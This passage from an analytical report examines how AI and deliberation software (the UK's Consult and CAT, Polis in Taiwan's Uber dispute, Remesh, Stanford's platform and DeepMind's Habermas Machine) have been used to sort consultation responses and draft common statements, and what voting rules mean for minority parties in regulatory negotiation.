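In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water industry regulation in England and Wales, used Consult on its call for evidence. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours and cost £240, or about half a penny per response. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which is less than two seconds per response, so they could only have checked a sample.

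The Independent Water Commission (2025) gives a fuller account of what the 50,114 responses were.

| Route | Responses |
|---|---|
| Official online questionnaire | 1,605 |
| Email and post | 164 |
| 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, joint campaign | 28,458 |
| Organise campaign | 15,741 |
| Surfers Against Sewage, separate survey | 3,176 |
| WildFish campaign | 970 |

Campaigns supplied 96 percent of the responses. Where a campaign had asked the same questions as the Commission, the Commission merged the answers into its main analysis. It considered the rest separately, including the WildFish responses, which all followed a single template.

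Many water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent long documents instead of answering the questionnaire. The Commission's policy experts read each one, and its report summarises a selection by type of organisation. So people, rather than the software that sorted the public's answers, read the submissions that most resembled opening positions in a negotiation.

The Commission's results suggest why it divided the work this way. One question asked people what they most wanted from the water system, and 361 respondents who ticked "other" explained what they meant. The top themes were nationalisation (19 percent), safe and clean water (16 percent) and climate resilience (11 percent). A minister can learn from this what is on people's minds, but a mediator can learn almost nothing about what a water company or an angling club would accept.

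The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the Incubator is based, got a similar result in a smaller exercise, using Consult's underlying software on 800 responses about digital inclusion. The Incubator found that officials identified the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write the full report.

### Where the tools stand

In September 2026, the Incubator was still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations. It had stopped accepting new ones and planned a wider release in 2027.

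The Department for Transport has moved faster. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reported in April that the department had rolled out its tools, which run on Google's models. The department had already used CAT on about 200,000 live responses totalling more than eight million words. It estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation (about 15,000 responses).

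The department requires officials to review the list of themes but makes it optional to check the labels on individual responses. It reasons that exact counts matter less than understanding the arguments, so officials should spend their time on the themes and on reading responses when they write the report. This is sensible if officials do read the responses, but a busy team might accept the counts without checking them and use the responses only for illustrative quotations.

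### What summaries leave out

A theme count at least keeps each response linked to its labels, so an official can go back and read the original. A prose summary condenses the material further, and a party who reads it sees only what the model included.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well models write such summaries. It introduces a dataset, DeliberationBank, that contains 300 opinions from people in the United States on each of ten questions, covering subjects such as tariffs, health insurance and tipping. The participants wrote their opinions separately, as people do in a consultation, and did not deliberate with each other.

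Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. A new group of 4,500 people judged them, with six people judging each summary. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with a second summary.

Since people could not rate every summary in a larger test, the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. They used 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of judgments for training and the other 900 for testing. DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. A correlation of 0.48 is too weak to trust the score of any single summary, but averages over thousands of scores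 are more informative.

The researchers used this judge to score 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100. CAT handles long inputs by splitting the responses into shuffled batches, running several passes over them and merging the resulting themes.

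To test how well the models represented minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought they disagreed with most Americans. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than the other writers. On tariffs, where few people put themselves in the minority, the gap was as large as 0.08, slightly more than the difference in average score between the best and worst models. On the question of how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

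A second analysis covered all ten questions and used software to pick out the unusual opinions. The average gap was 0.0364, compared with 0.0011 when the researchers chose the same number of opinions at random. The gap varied little between models, from 0.0310 to 0.0404.

Some gap is unavoidable, because a short text has to leave something out and the rarest views are the obvious ones to omit. DeliberationJudge may also underrate how well a summary covers an unusual opinion. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are considerably more capable. But the gap was much the same in the best of those models as in tiny ones, so greater capability alone may not close it. Instructing the model to report every distinct objection, however rare, might help more.

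The order of the opinions seems to matter less. The paper lists order bias among its findings, but its appendix doesn't support this. The researchers gave two models up to 1,000 opinions at a time and checked whether the summaries better represented those near the beginning or the end, but the scores showed no consistent pattern. Because the test covered only two models, an agency that uses a different one could shuffle the responses, summarise them again and compare the results.

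### Why counting suits a poll better than a dispute

The most common answer in a consultation can't be treated as a finding in the way a poll result can, because people choose whether to respond and so don't form a representative sample. The Department for Transport acknowledges this. In its guidance, it tells officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving a percentage, and in its evaluation, it notes that a common theme is not necessarily more important to the decision. Organisers can also raise a count by recruiting supporters, as the water campaigns did openly, or by sending automated responses, as happened in a UK consultation on vaping.

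How many respondents raise a point matters even less in a negotiation, where the important questions are whether a party can block the deal and whether what it says is true. If the tank-truck association that sued over the gasoline rule had sent one submission to a consultation with 10,000 responses, its complaint would have made up 0.01 percent of the total. Consult's ranking test would not have covered it, and a model writing a one-page summary would probably have left it out.

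A technical objection may come from only one respondent. Suppose that 6,000 people write to support a limit on emissions and one instrument maker writes that no monitor on the market can measure concentrations as low as the limit. If the instrument maker is right, the agency can't enforce the rule as written, however many people support it. US agencies must answer significant comments even when only one person makes them.

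Sorting responses by theme also separates a demand from its conditions. If the plant and the campaigners from the earlier example both wrote about the deadline, a count would record two mentions of "timing", and the mediator would not learn that the plant would accept a deeper cut in return for a delay. CAT's reviewers also found that the tool sometimes misclassified whether a response was for or against something, or inferred more than the response said.

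Some of CAT's features suit a dispute better. It can list themes separately for organisations and the public, so a campaign with 28,000 supporters does not obscure the views of a dozen water companies. It can flag responses that contain concrete proposals or technical expertise. It also looks for what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that matter to the policy.

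The department reports that CAT found 90 percent of the golden insights on the final, human-approved list. This figure may be too high, because the reviewers started from the tool's own list and added what they noticed in a random sample of responses. If three responses out of 10,000 make a crucial point, a random sample of 200 has only about a 6 percent chance of including any of them. If the tool missed that point, the reviewers would usually miss it too, and the score would stay high. A better test would be to hide a few known technical objections in a large set of responses and count how many the tool finds.

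Until someone runs that test, people should read every submission from an organisation in full, including those sent through the ordinary questionnaire. In the water review, 591 respondents answered the question about which organisation or group they represented. At twenty minutes each, one official could read all of their submissions in about 200 hours, or a little over five working weeks. A convener could also use a list of these organisations and groups to look for affected groups that are not represented in the negotiation. The software can sort the other tens of thousands of responses, and the same official should read anything it flags as unusual or labels as giving no reason.

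## Public deliberations run with software and what followed from them

People who answer a consultation don't see each other's responses, so they can't learn which of their demands the other side might accept. Since 2015, governments and civil-society groups have tried software that shows participants each other's views and searches for statements that opposing groups both support. The best-known case, from Taiwan, is also the closest to a regulatory negotiation, because a company and an established trade both stood to lose money.

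### How Taiwan used Polis in the Uber dispute

In 2014, protesters occupied government buildings in Taiwan over a trade deal with China. The government then invited some of the activists to build a better way for the public to express its views, and g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, created vTaiwan. It combined online discussion of proposed laws with face-to-face meetings (*The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, MIT Technology Review, 2018).

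At first, the process required every domestic stakeholder to turn up and agree. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run it and later became Taiwan's digital minister, said this did not work for Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. In the summer of 2015, the organisers asked the public about Uber through Polis, an American program for collecting opinions.

On Polis, participants write short statements that each express one opinion. They also vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, but they can't reply to them. The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Polis uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the voting patterns that best separate the participants, and places everyone on a two-dimensional map. It then uses k-means clustering to group the people on the map who voted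 alike.

Suppose taxi drivers vote to ban Uber and its passengers vote against a ban, but both want drivers to carry insurance. The vote on the ban pushes the two groups apart on the Polis map, while the insurance statement appears as common ground. Participants can see this as it happens, which encourages them to write statements that the other group might support. Polis uses only the votes, not the text of the statements, so it needed no language model and was in use years before today's models existed.

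Moats and Tseng independently analysed the Uber data in *Sorting a Public?*. Over about a month, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, or about 27 per person. Human moderators wrote the opening statements and reworded or removed others that were unclear, repetitive or contained several opinions. One moderator deleted several statements that accused the government of failing to enforce the law against Uber, possibly because they were too long. A shorter statement, saying that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens had no need to comment, received the most negative votes.

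Polis sorted the participants into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Its developers described the final two as pro-Uber and anti-Uber. Moats and Tseng found the boundary much less clear. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked the service and objected only to its legal status, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted compulsory insurance. The opening question, which asked whether Uber needed to follow the same laws as taxi companies, also encouraged yes-or-no answers. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two separate camps may have hardened the division, though they can't establish this from their data.

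Group size is a poor measure of bargaining power. MIT Technology Review reported that the anti-Uber group was about twice as large as the pro-Uber group after a few days, but that the pro-Uber group seemed larger by the end. This is one reason to treat the results as a guide to what people might accept rather than as a decision. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) similarly warn against binding uses of such systems because the picture of "what the group wants" depends partly on the designers' choices.

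### What the parties agreed, and what happened next

Almost everyone approved seven statements, including calls for a fair regulatory regime, registration of private passenger vehicles, and freedom for drivers to work for several fleets. These three did not settle the hardest question, whether Uber was a transport company or a technology platform.

The bargaining took place at a livestreamed meeting on 27 August 2015, which Tang helped moderate. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* records what each side offered:

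- Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister.
- Taiwan Taxi Fleet promised better service in exchange for demand-based pricing.
- A taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on mutually agreeable terms.

In May 2016, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. It planned to allow taxis in colours other than yellow from that July, and to permit high-end app-based services as long as they did not undercut existing ones.

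The dispute continued anyway. Later that year, legislators raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million (about $780,000), according to The Drive. Fortune's *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan* (2017) reported that Uber had accumulated more than $10 million in fines by February 2017. The company suspended its app on 10 February, saying in *We Look Forward To Serving You Again* (2017) that the regulatory environment made its service impossible. It returned two months later through licensed rental-car companies, Fortune (2017) reported.

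In 2019, the transport ministry also proposed changing the rental-car rules. Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the ministry had excluded drivers, rental companies, consumers and platforms from its consultation. Tang later described a settlement in which Uber operates as a registered taxi fleet and never undercuts the meter, while taxis can raise prices when demand is high.

This settlement resembles what people had supported in 2015, so the Polis exercise may have identified workable terms early. But the fines probably did more to make Uber accept those terms, since a Polis map showing that both sides support registration doesn't make registering cheaper for a company than ignoring the law. In 2015, Uber's best alternative to an agreement was to keep operating and pay modest penalties, and it promised only to "encourage" drivers to comply. The new maximum fine was more than 160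 times the old one.

### vTaiwan after Uber

The other frequently cited success involved online alcohol sales. Merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups worried about children buying alcohol had argued with the finance ministry for about four years. In March 2016, about 450 people began proposing and voting on solutions through vTaiwan. Within weeks, they recommended restricting sales to a few platforms and distributors, accepting only credit cards, and having buyers collect their orders from convenience stores. The government put these ideas into a draft bill, but a new administration took office that year and withdrew all pending bills, and the alcohol bill never became law.

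vTaiwan's headline success rate is hard to interpret. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?*, last updated in December 2023, counts more than 28 cases, 80 percent of which led to "some decisive government action". That could mean a law, such as the one that created a testing regime for financial technology, or something much weaker. The government never had to follow the results, and according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, it could also refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan at all. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create the process, called it "a tiger without teeth". Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes him as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018.

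Taiwan's government put more effort into Join, its own petition platform. An agency that takes part in a deliberation there has to respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures. This doesn't bind the agency to the result, but makes it more awkward to ignore. A regulator could make the same promise before asking parties to spend time on a deliberation.

Five to seven active volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, and their events draw about 50 people on average. The volunteers have started using language models to summarise the opinions of each Polis group and suggest why the groups disagree, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. Participants then vote on whether the summaries are accurate.

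The volunteers learned why that check is important when they discussed Taiwan's new fraud law in December 2024. They asked a model to remove offensive or emotional wording from people's comments. One comment used a Mandarin word that can mean an ordinary driver, a person who withdraws money for fraudsters, or a victim of money laundering. The model replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which changed who the comment was about and confused other participants.

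The effect on policy has been modest. The volunteers submitted a proposal on the fraud law through Join, where it gained enough support for a follow-up meeting, planned for October 2025. They also say a human rights commission used some of their feedback in its recommendations on a draft AI law. They have no figures on how many policies their work has changed.

### A language model between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

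The Israeli–Palestinian conflict is probably the most contentious subject on which organisers have used a language model to find common ground. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that ran from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society organisations. More than 100 peacebuilders took part. The organisers treated them as three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel.

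Each group first held a separate dialogue, in which participants named their red lines, meaning things they would not do and things they could not accept from the other side. Some of these matched: Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they could not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared such results with the other groups before any joint meeting, as a mediator might carry a reassuring message between private meetings.

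One red line set by Israeli Jews ruled out any "justification" of the attack of 7 October 2023, and others feared that this would prevent any discussion of its causes. A small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders talked it through without the model and agreed that people could explain why the attack happened but not call it morally right.

The search for common statements began on Remesh, a commercial platform, where participants answered open questions and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Software predicted the votes they had not cast, then ranked each statement by its lowest level of support in any group. For example, a statement with 95, 90 and 60 percent support in three groups ranks below one with 80, 78 and 79 percent, even though its average is higher. A second method, adapted from the fact-checking notes on the social network X, picked up statements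 that this rule might wrongly exclude.

In the third step, GPT-4 extracted the distinct ideas from the top-ranked statements and wrote a clear version of each, with the aim of keeping the participants' own words. Language experts compared these versions with the originals, and representatives of each side reviewed them. All participants then voted on every statement, this time with no predicted votes.

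About 120 people joined the final dialogue. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90 percent support in every group. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. The other demands included an international fund and a coalition to help rebuild Gaza. The organisers put the five demands into a joint letter for the Alliance to use in its advocacy, but no government had promised to act on it.

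The result shows that a model can help write statements that people on different sides of a war will endorse. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, because everyone involved was already working for peace and other people would have to pay for and carry out their demands. A chemical company that signs a draft rule has to pay for the equipment itself. High support also falls short of consent from every party. In a regulatory negotiation, the 10 percent who disagree might include the company that sues.

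Konya, who works for Remesh, and colleagues also made no comparison with human drafters. They call the project a case study rather than research, and they published only some of its results. Native speakers compared versions of the Hebrew and Arabic statements without knowing how the team had produced them, and always preferred the ones made with instructions and examples in their own language. This may be the project's most transferable finding, and a regulator working in several languages could run the same test cheaply.

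### Software that runs the discussion

Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform moderates live video discussions. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who designed it, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. It mostly serves deliberative polls, whose participants answer the same survey before and after the discussion.

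Participants meet in groups of about 8 to 15 and join a visible queue to speak. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026). The platform keeps time, displays arguments the organisers approved in advance, and privately prompts quiet participants to speak. It can also suggest an approved argument that the group has neglected. Groups vote anonymously on procedural matters. Software flags abusive language, and human supervisors are available to handle problems it can't resolve.

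*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) calls this platform an AI mediator, which overstates what it does. The platform has no chatbot to lead the conversation, and it doesn't summarise, express opinions, correct false statements or try to produce agreement. Gelauff and colleagues have used a language model to score the quality of contributions from the transcripts, but only after the discussion, and they describe the scores as somewhat noisy.

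There is fairly good evidence that software can replace a human moderator. In a Finnish experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or on the software platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Results were much the same in an audio-only trial in Nepal, where technical problems were more common.

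These results concern opinion change among citizens, and nobody in a deliberative poll has to agree on anything. Some of the platform's rules would also work badly in a negotiation. A negotiator can't explain a technical objection in 45 seconds, and a false claim about what a monitor can measure would go unanswered unless another participant challenged it. The platform sends private messages to encourage people to speak, whereas Harter helped the wood-stove talks by privately telling a lawyer to stop. The software would be better suited to large public sessions held before a committee meets.

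Attendance is also a problem. When Taiwan used the platform to discuss AI regulation in March 2024, 468 people were assigned to rooms for two-hour sessions. They spent 582 hours there in total, or about an hour and a quarter each on average. Absences and early departures matter more in a negotiation than in a poll, because a negotiation can fail if one party is missing. The digital ministry published a report on the event, but Gelauff and colleagues' catalogue of deliberations does not track what authorities did with the results.

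### Who has actually used a model

| Case | Stakes | Authority | Language model's job | Outcome | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | Income and legal status of Uber and taxi firms | Ministries took part but weren't bound | None | New rules, then heavy fines and a later settlement | Independent study of the voting |
| vTaiwan on alcohol sales, 2016 | Merchants' sales, children's safety | Government drafted a bill | None | New administration withdrew the bill | Press account |
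| vTaiwan on the fraud law, 2024 | Crime prevention and civil rights | None | Summarising and rewording | Proposal on Join, follow-up meeting | Organisers' account |
| Peacebuilders, 2024 | War, but participants conceded little | None | Combining and wording statements | Joint letter for advocacy | Organisers' case study |
| Stanford platform in Finland, 2023 | Citizens' views on drugs and fuel tax | None | None in the discussion | Opinion shifts similar to those with human moderators | Randomised experiment |

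None of these cases used a language model with organised parties that had the power to block a rule. The Uber dispute involved such parties but no model, and the parties made their concessions in a meeting with human moderators. The fraud-law discussion and the peacebuilders' dialogues used a model without such parties. Since 2025, US cities and states have begun running their own online exercises, one of which may be an exception.

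The United Nations has used deliberation software in settings closer to formal negotiations. It has run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh since 2020, including some that supported ceasefire talks in Libya. The Libyan dialogues supplemented the negotiators' work. Remesh's method of collecting and predicting votes doesn't require a language model.

Parties may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. Respondents saw no AI output, so experience might change their minds. Still, a regulator can't reach an agreement if a union or company whose signature it needs refuses to take part.

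A cautious first trial could follow the sequence Taiwan used for Uber. The public would vote on short statements, a model would turn the results into a draft agenda, and each party would correct the draft before a human mediator opened the talks. The parties could then catch the model's mistakes before conceding anything.

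## Drafting a statement that opposed groups will endorse

Polis and Remesh mainly look for common ground among statements that participants have already written. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes the common statement itself. Like a caucus mediator, it deals with each person in private. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported tests of the system with 5,734 people in the UK. Most later work on group statements, short texts that all members of a group can endorse, builds on this design or criticizes it.

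### From private opinions to a draft

Groups usually had five members, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words.
2. The machine drafted several group statements.
3. The members rated and ranked the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner.
4. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winner.
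5. The machine drafted revised statements, using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner.
6. The members ranked the revised drafts, and the same rule picked a second winner.
7. The members chose between the two winners.

The machine does a lot of selecting before anyone sees a draft. One language model writes 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller one, called a reward model, reads a member's opinion and scores each candidate by how much that member is likely to agree with it. DeepMind trained the reward model on rankings from earlier participants, so that the gap between two scores gives the chance that the member prefers one statement to the other:

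P(member prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a member's score for draft A is one point higher than for draft B, the predicted chance that the member prefers A is 73 percent. The software turns each member's scores into a ranking, counts the rankings as ballots, and keeps the winning draft. It repeats this simulated election for each draft it shows the group.

The machine therefore predicts people's preferences before collecting them, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. If it misjudges a company's priorities, it may discard the only draft the company would have accepted, without the company ever knowing the draft existed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, by members of the same team, suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. In a negotiation, this check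 should be compulsory, like the read-back of an interview profile.

When the team removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The trained system, which used a 2022 DeepMind model called Chinchilla, also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only written instructions. Current models are far more capable than either, so that advantage may no longer hold.

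A regulator would find the training hard to copy. DeepMind used data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, discussing 1,630 questions. No regulator is likely to have thousands of rankings from unions and trade associations comparing draft rules, and a reward model trained on citizens' rankings may predict organisations' preferences badly.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. For each question, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time.

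The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tended to like longer statements. But members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

An outside panel of 155 people also rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no detectable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The paper's abstract calls the machine's statements "more informative, clear, and unbiased". The word "unbiased" appears to be based on a narrower finding, that the panel thought the machine's statements less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

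The machine's 56 to 44 lead over amateurs is modest, and the experiment left out much of a professional mediator's work. It compared first drafts, with no critique round in which a professional would have taken the draft back to each member, asked what was wrong with it and tried again. The machine's clearer advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and the mediators needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues regard speed and scale as more important than beating human mediators.

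The critique round improves the machine's drafts. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might favour a revision simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new drafts. Members preferred the drafts that used their critiques. For a regulator this is probably the most useful result in the study, because it supports revising drafts in response to critiques, which human mediators already do and a model can repeat at little expense.

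### How far the groups moved

The researchers also measured whether members' views moved closer together. Before and after the discussions, each person rated a position such as "Taxes are too high". The group's agreement score was the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60.

The score rose by about eight points on average, with rises of 5.9 to 9.3 points across the three sets of groups. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so an eight-point rise is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. This counts people who only somewhat agree, and in a negotiation two parties can both want lower emissions and still disagree about the percentage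 cut.

The agreement score did not change in 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. The drafting and voting must therefore contribute something beyond information. When members preferred the human mediator's statement, their views converged by a similar amount, so the effect may come from caucus mediation in general and depend little on who does the drafting.

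Participants reported no change of view in 60 percent of discussions and a move towards the group in 30 percent. Yet in two-thirds of discussions they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of their current view.

The last test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation selected to match the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

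| Position | Share in favour before | Share in favour after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |
| Oppose free childcare from birth | 33% | 41% | Not significant |
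| Brexit | No change | No change | None |

Because there were nine questions, one or two of the weaker shifts could be due to chance. The Brexit question is the most relevant to a regulator. By 2023 people in the UK had argued about Brexit for years, and many had organised their politics around it. Three sessions with the machine produced no measurable change in their views. Parties to a regulatory dispute usually arrive with positions at least as settled, and with members or shareholders who expect them to hold firm.

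Nobody in these experiments had anything to lose by endorsing a statement, and the machine accepted their opinions as given. It cannot check facts, so a false technical claim can end up in the group statement. The assembly also left out the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies normally hear. In 2026 the team still listed as an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

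### How much weight the minority gets

Ordinary summaries tend to under-represent minority views. Tessler and colleagues tested whether group statements do the same. They used software that converts text into a list of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's position.

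In the first drafts, the minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group (29 percent). After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, a weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 moves it to 0.28. The first draft favoured the majority, and the revision favoured it less after the minority objected.

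In the discussions themselves, the side that began larger still grew more often, in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, compared with 20 to 26 percent for the smaller side.

The measure is also rough. Positions on the line correlated at only 0.64 with people's stated positions. A more serious problem for a negotiation is that a vague statement can land in the middle of the line, just as a real compromise can. For example, a union might accept a rule on condition that a worker sits on the safety committee. If the draft drops that condition but uses moderate language, the union's weight could still look adequate.

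These figures are also averages, so they show only how the machine usually treated minorities. A party about to make a concession will want to know what the procedure guarantees in its own case, which depends largely on the voting rule.

### How the voting rule decides whose draft wins

Suppose five parties are choosing among three drafts of a rule on emissions monitoring. Draft A requires monitors at every plant, draft B only at the largest plants, and draft C at none. A union and two campaign groups rank them A, B, C, while two companies rank them in the reverse order.

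The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. (If no draft beat all the others, the method would compare chains of victories.) The companies get their last choice, even though B was everyone's second choice. DeepMind picked this method because near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which is useful when a model writes 16 candidates that may differ by only a few words.

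Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that a rule this favourable to majorities is the wrong tool for finding common ground. They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group of voters can block a draft if there are enough other drafts that every one of them prefers to it, and a larger group needs fewer. The exact condition is:

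share of drafts they all prefer > 1 − (voters in the group / all voters)

The core is the set of drafts that no group can block. In the example, the two companies are two-fifths of the voters, so they can block a draft only if they both prefer more than three-fifths of the drafts to it. The other three parties can block a draft if they all prefer more than two-fifths of the drafts to it.

| Draft | Possible blockers | Drafts they all prefer | Needed | Blocked? |
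|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two companies | B and C, 0.67 | More than 0.6 | Yes |
| B | Two companies | C, 0.33 | More than 0.6 | No |
| B | Union and campaigners | A, 0.33 | More than 0.4 | No |
| C | Union and campaigners | A and B, 0.67 | More than 0.4 | Yes |

Each side vetoes its worst option, which leaves B. Unlike DeepMind's average weights, the veto protects groups of any size in every election.

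The proportional veto gives little power to a party acting alone, however. On a committee of 25, a single member is 4 percent of the voters and can block a draft only if they prefer more than 96 percent of the options to it. If the model writes 16 candidates, a member who ranks a draft last prefers 15 of the 16, or 94 percent, and can't block it. A member could veto even their last choice only if there were at least 26 candidates. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, by contrast, any member can normally refuse consensus. The proportional veto is therefore better suited to choosing which draft a mediator should put to the committee than to deciding whether the committee has agreed.

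The result also depends on which drafts the model writes. Suppose it produces two nearly identical versions of A, making four drafts in all. The companies now prefer only half the drafts to A, less than the three-fifths they need to block it. The other side prefers both versions of A to B, which is enough to block B. The redundant draft therefore gives the majority its first choice. Chooi and colleagues recognise that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In a negotiation, the simplest safeguard would be to let each side submit the same number of drafts and have the mediator remove duplicates before the vote.

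### Tests of the newer methods

For large populations, Chooi and colleagues propose a shortcut. Software draws many statements, picks a voter at random, deletes that voter's least favourite, and repeats until one statement is left. They prove that with enough statements, the last one will very probably be in the core or close to it. The shortcut is unreliable with three drafts and five parties, where it would leave B only 48 percent of the time. A committee can avoid this problem because software can check every draft against the exact condition when drafts and voters are few.

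The researchers tested several methods on simulated voters. A language model ranked 100 statements for each voter on each of six topics, and each method saw a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated how far they would have to raise the blocking threshold before no group in the full population could block the chosen statement. An increase of zero means the statement is already in the core.

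The gap between the two methods was largest on abortion, where the Schulze method averaged 0.011 and a method that picks from the sample's core averaged 0.0008. The core method did better, but both values are small. The monitoring example shows that the Schulze method can ignore a large minority, though the simulation suggests that it seldom does so badly with many voters and statements. A committee with two entrenched blocs and a handful of drafts is closer to the monitoring example than to the simulation.

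The larger failure came from asking a model to write the common ground directly, without a vote.

| Method, on abortion | Mixed voters | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from the sample's core | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model writes a statement from the 20 samples | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model writes it from descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Pick a statement at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

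With mixed voters, the model's own compromise worked well. With conservative voters, a model that had read 20 of their statements did worse than picking one of them at random, probably because it wrote what the general public would find reasonable. Rulemaking committees are not a cross-section of the public either, so a model's tendency toward moderate wording could mislead a mediator working with, say, eight refiners and two environmental groups. All the voters in this test were simulated, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to real people.

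Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply fairness while the statement is being written instead of through a vote. They represent each person with a language model that has been given that person's opinion. The software builds the statement word by word, scoring several possible continuations by how likely each person's model would be to write them. It searches for the complete statement whose lowest score across the group is as high as possible. In a group of three, a statement that every model is fairly likely to write beats one that two models are very likely to write and the third is very unlikely to write.

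By this measure, the least satisfied person did better than under the Habermas Machine. But the measure came from the models, and no people judged the statements. It also fits bargaining poorly, because it is based on whether a party would have written the text. Parties regularly sign things they would never have written, provided they get something in return, as the owners of the power station near the Grand Canyon did.

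None of these methods checks whether a party would rather have no agreement. The companies in the monitoring example prefer B to A, but if they expect to win in court they will reject both. A mediator could add "no agreement" to the list that each party ranks, and discard any draft that an essential signatory ranks below it. If no drafts are left, the mediator has learned early that better drafting won't help.

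### Whether agreement is the right goal

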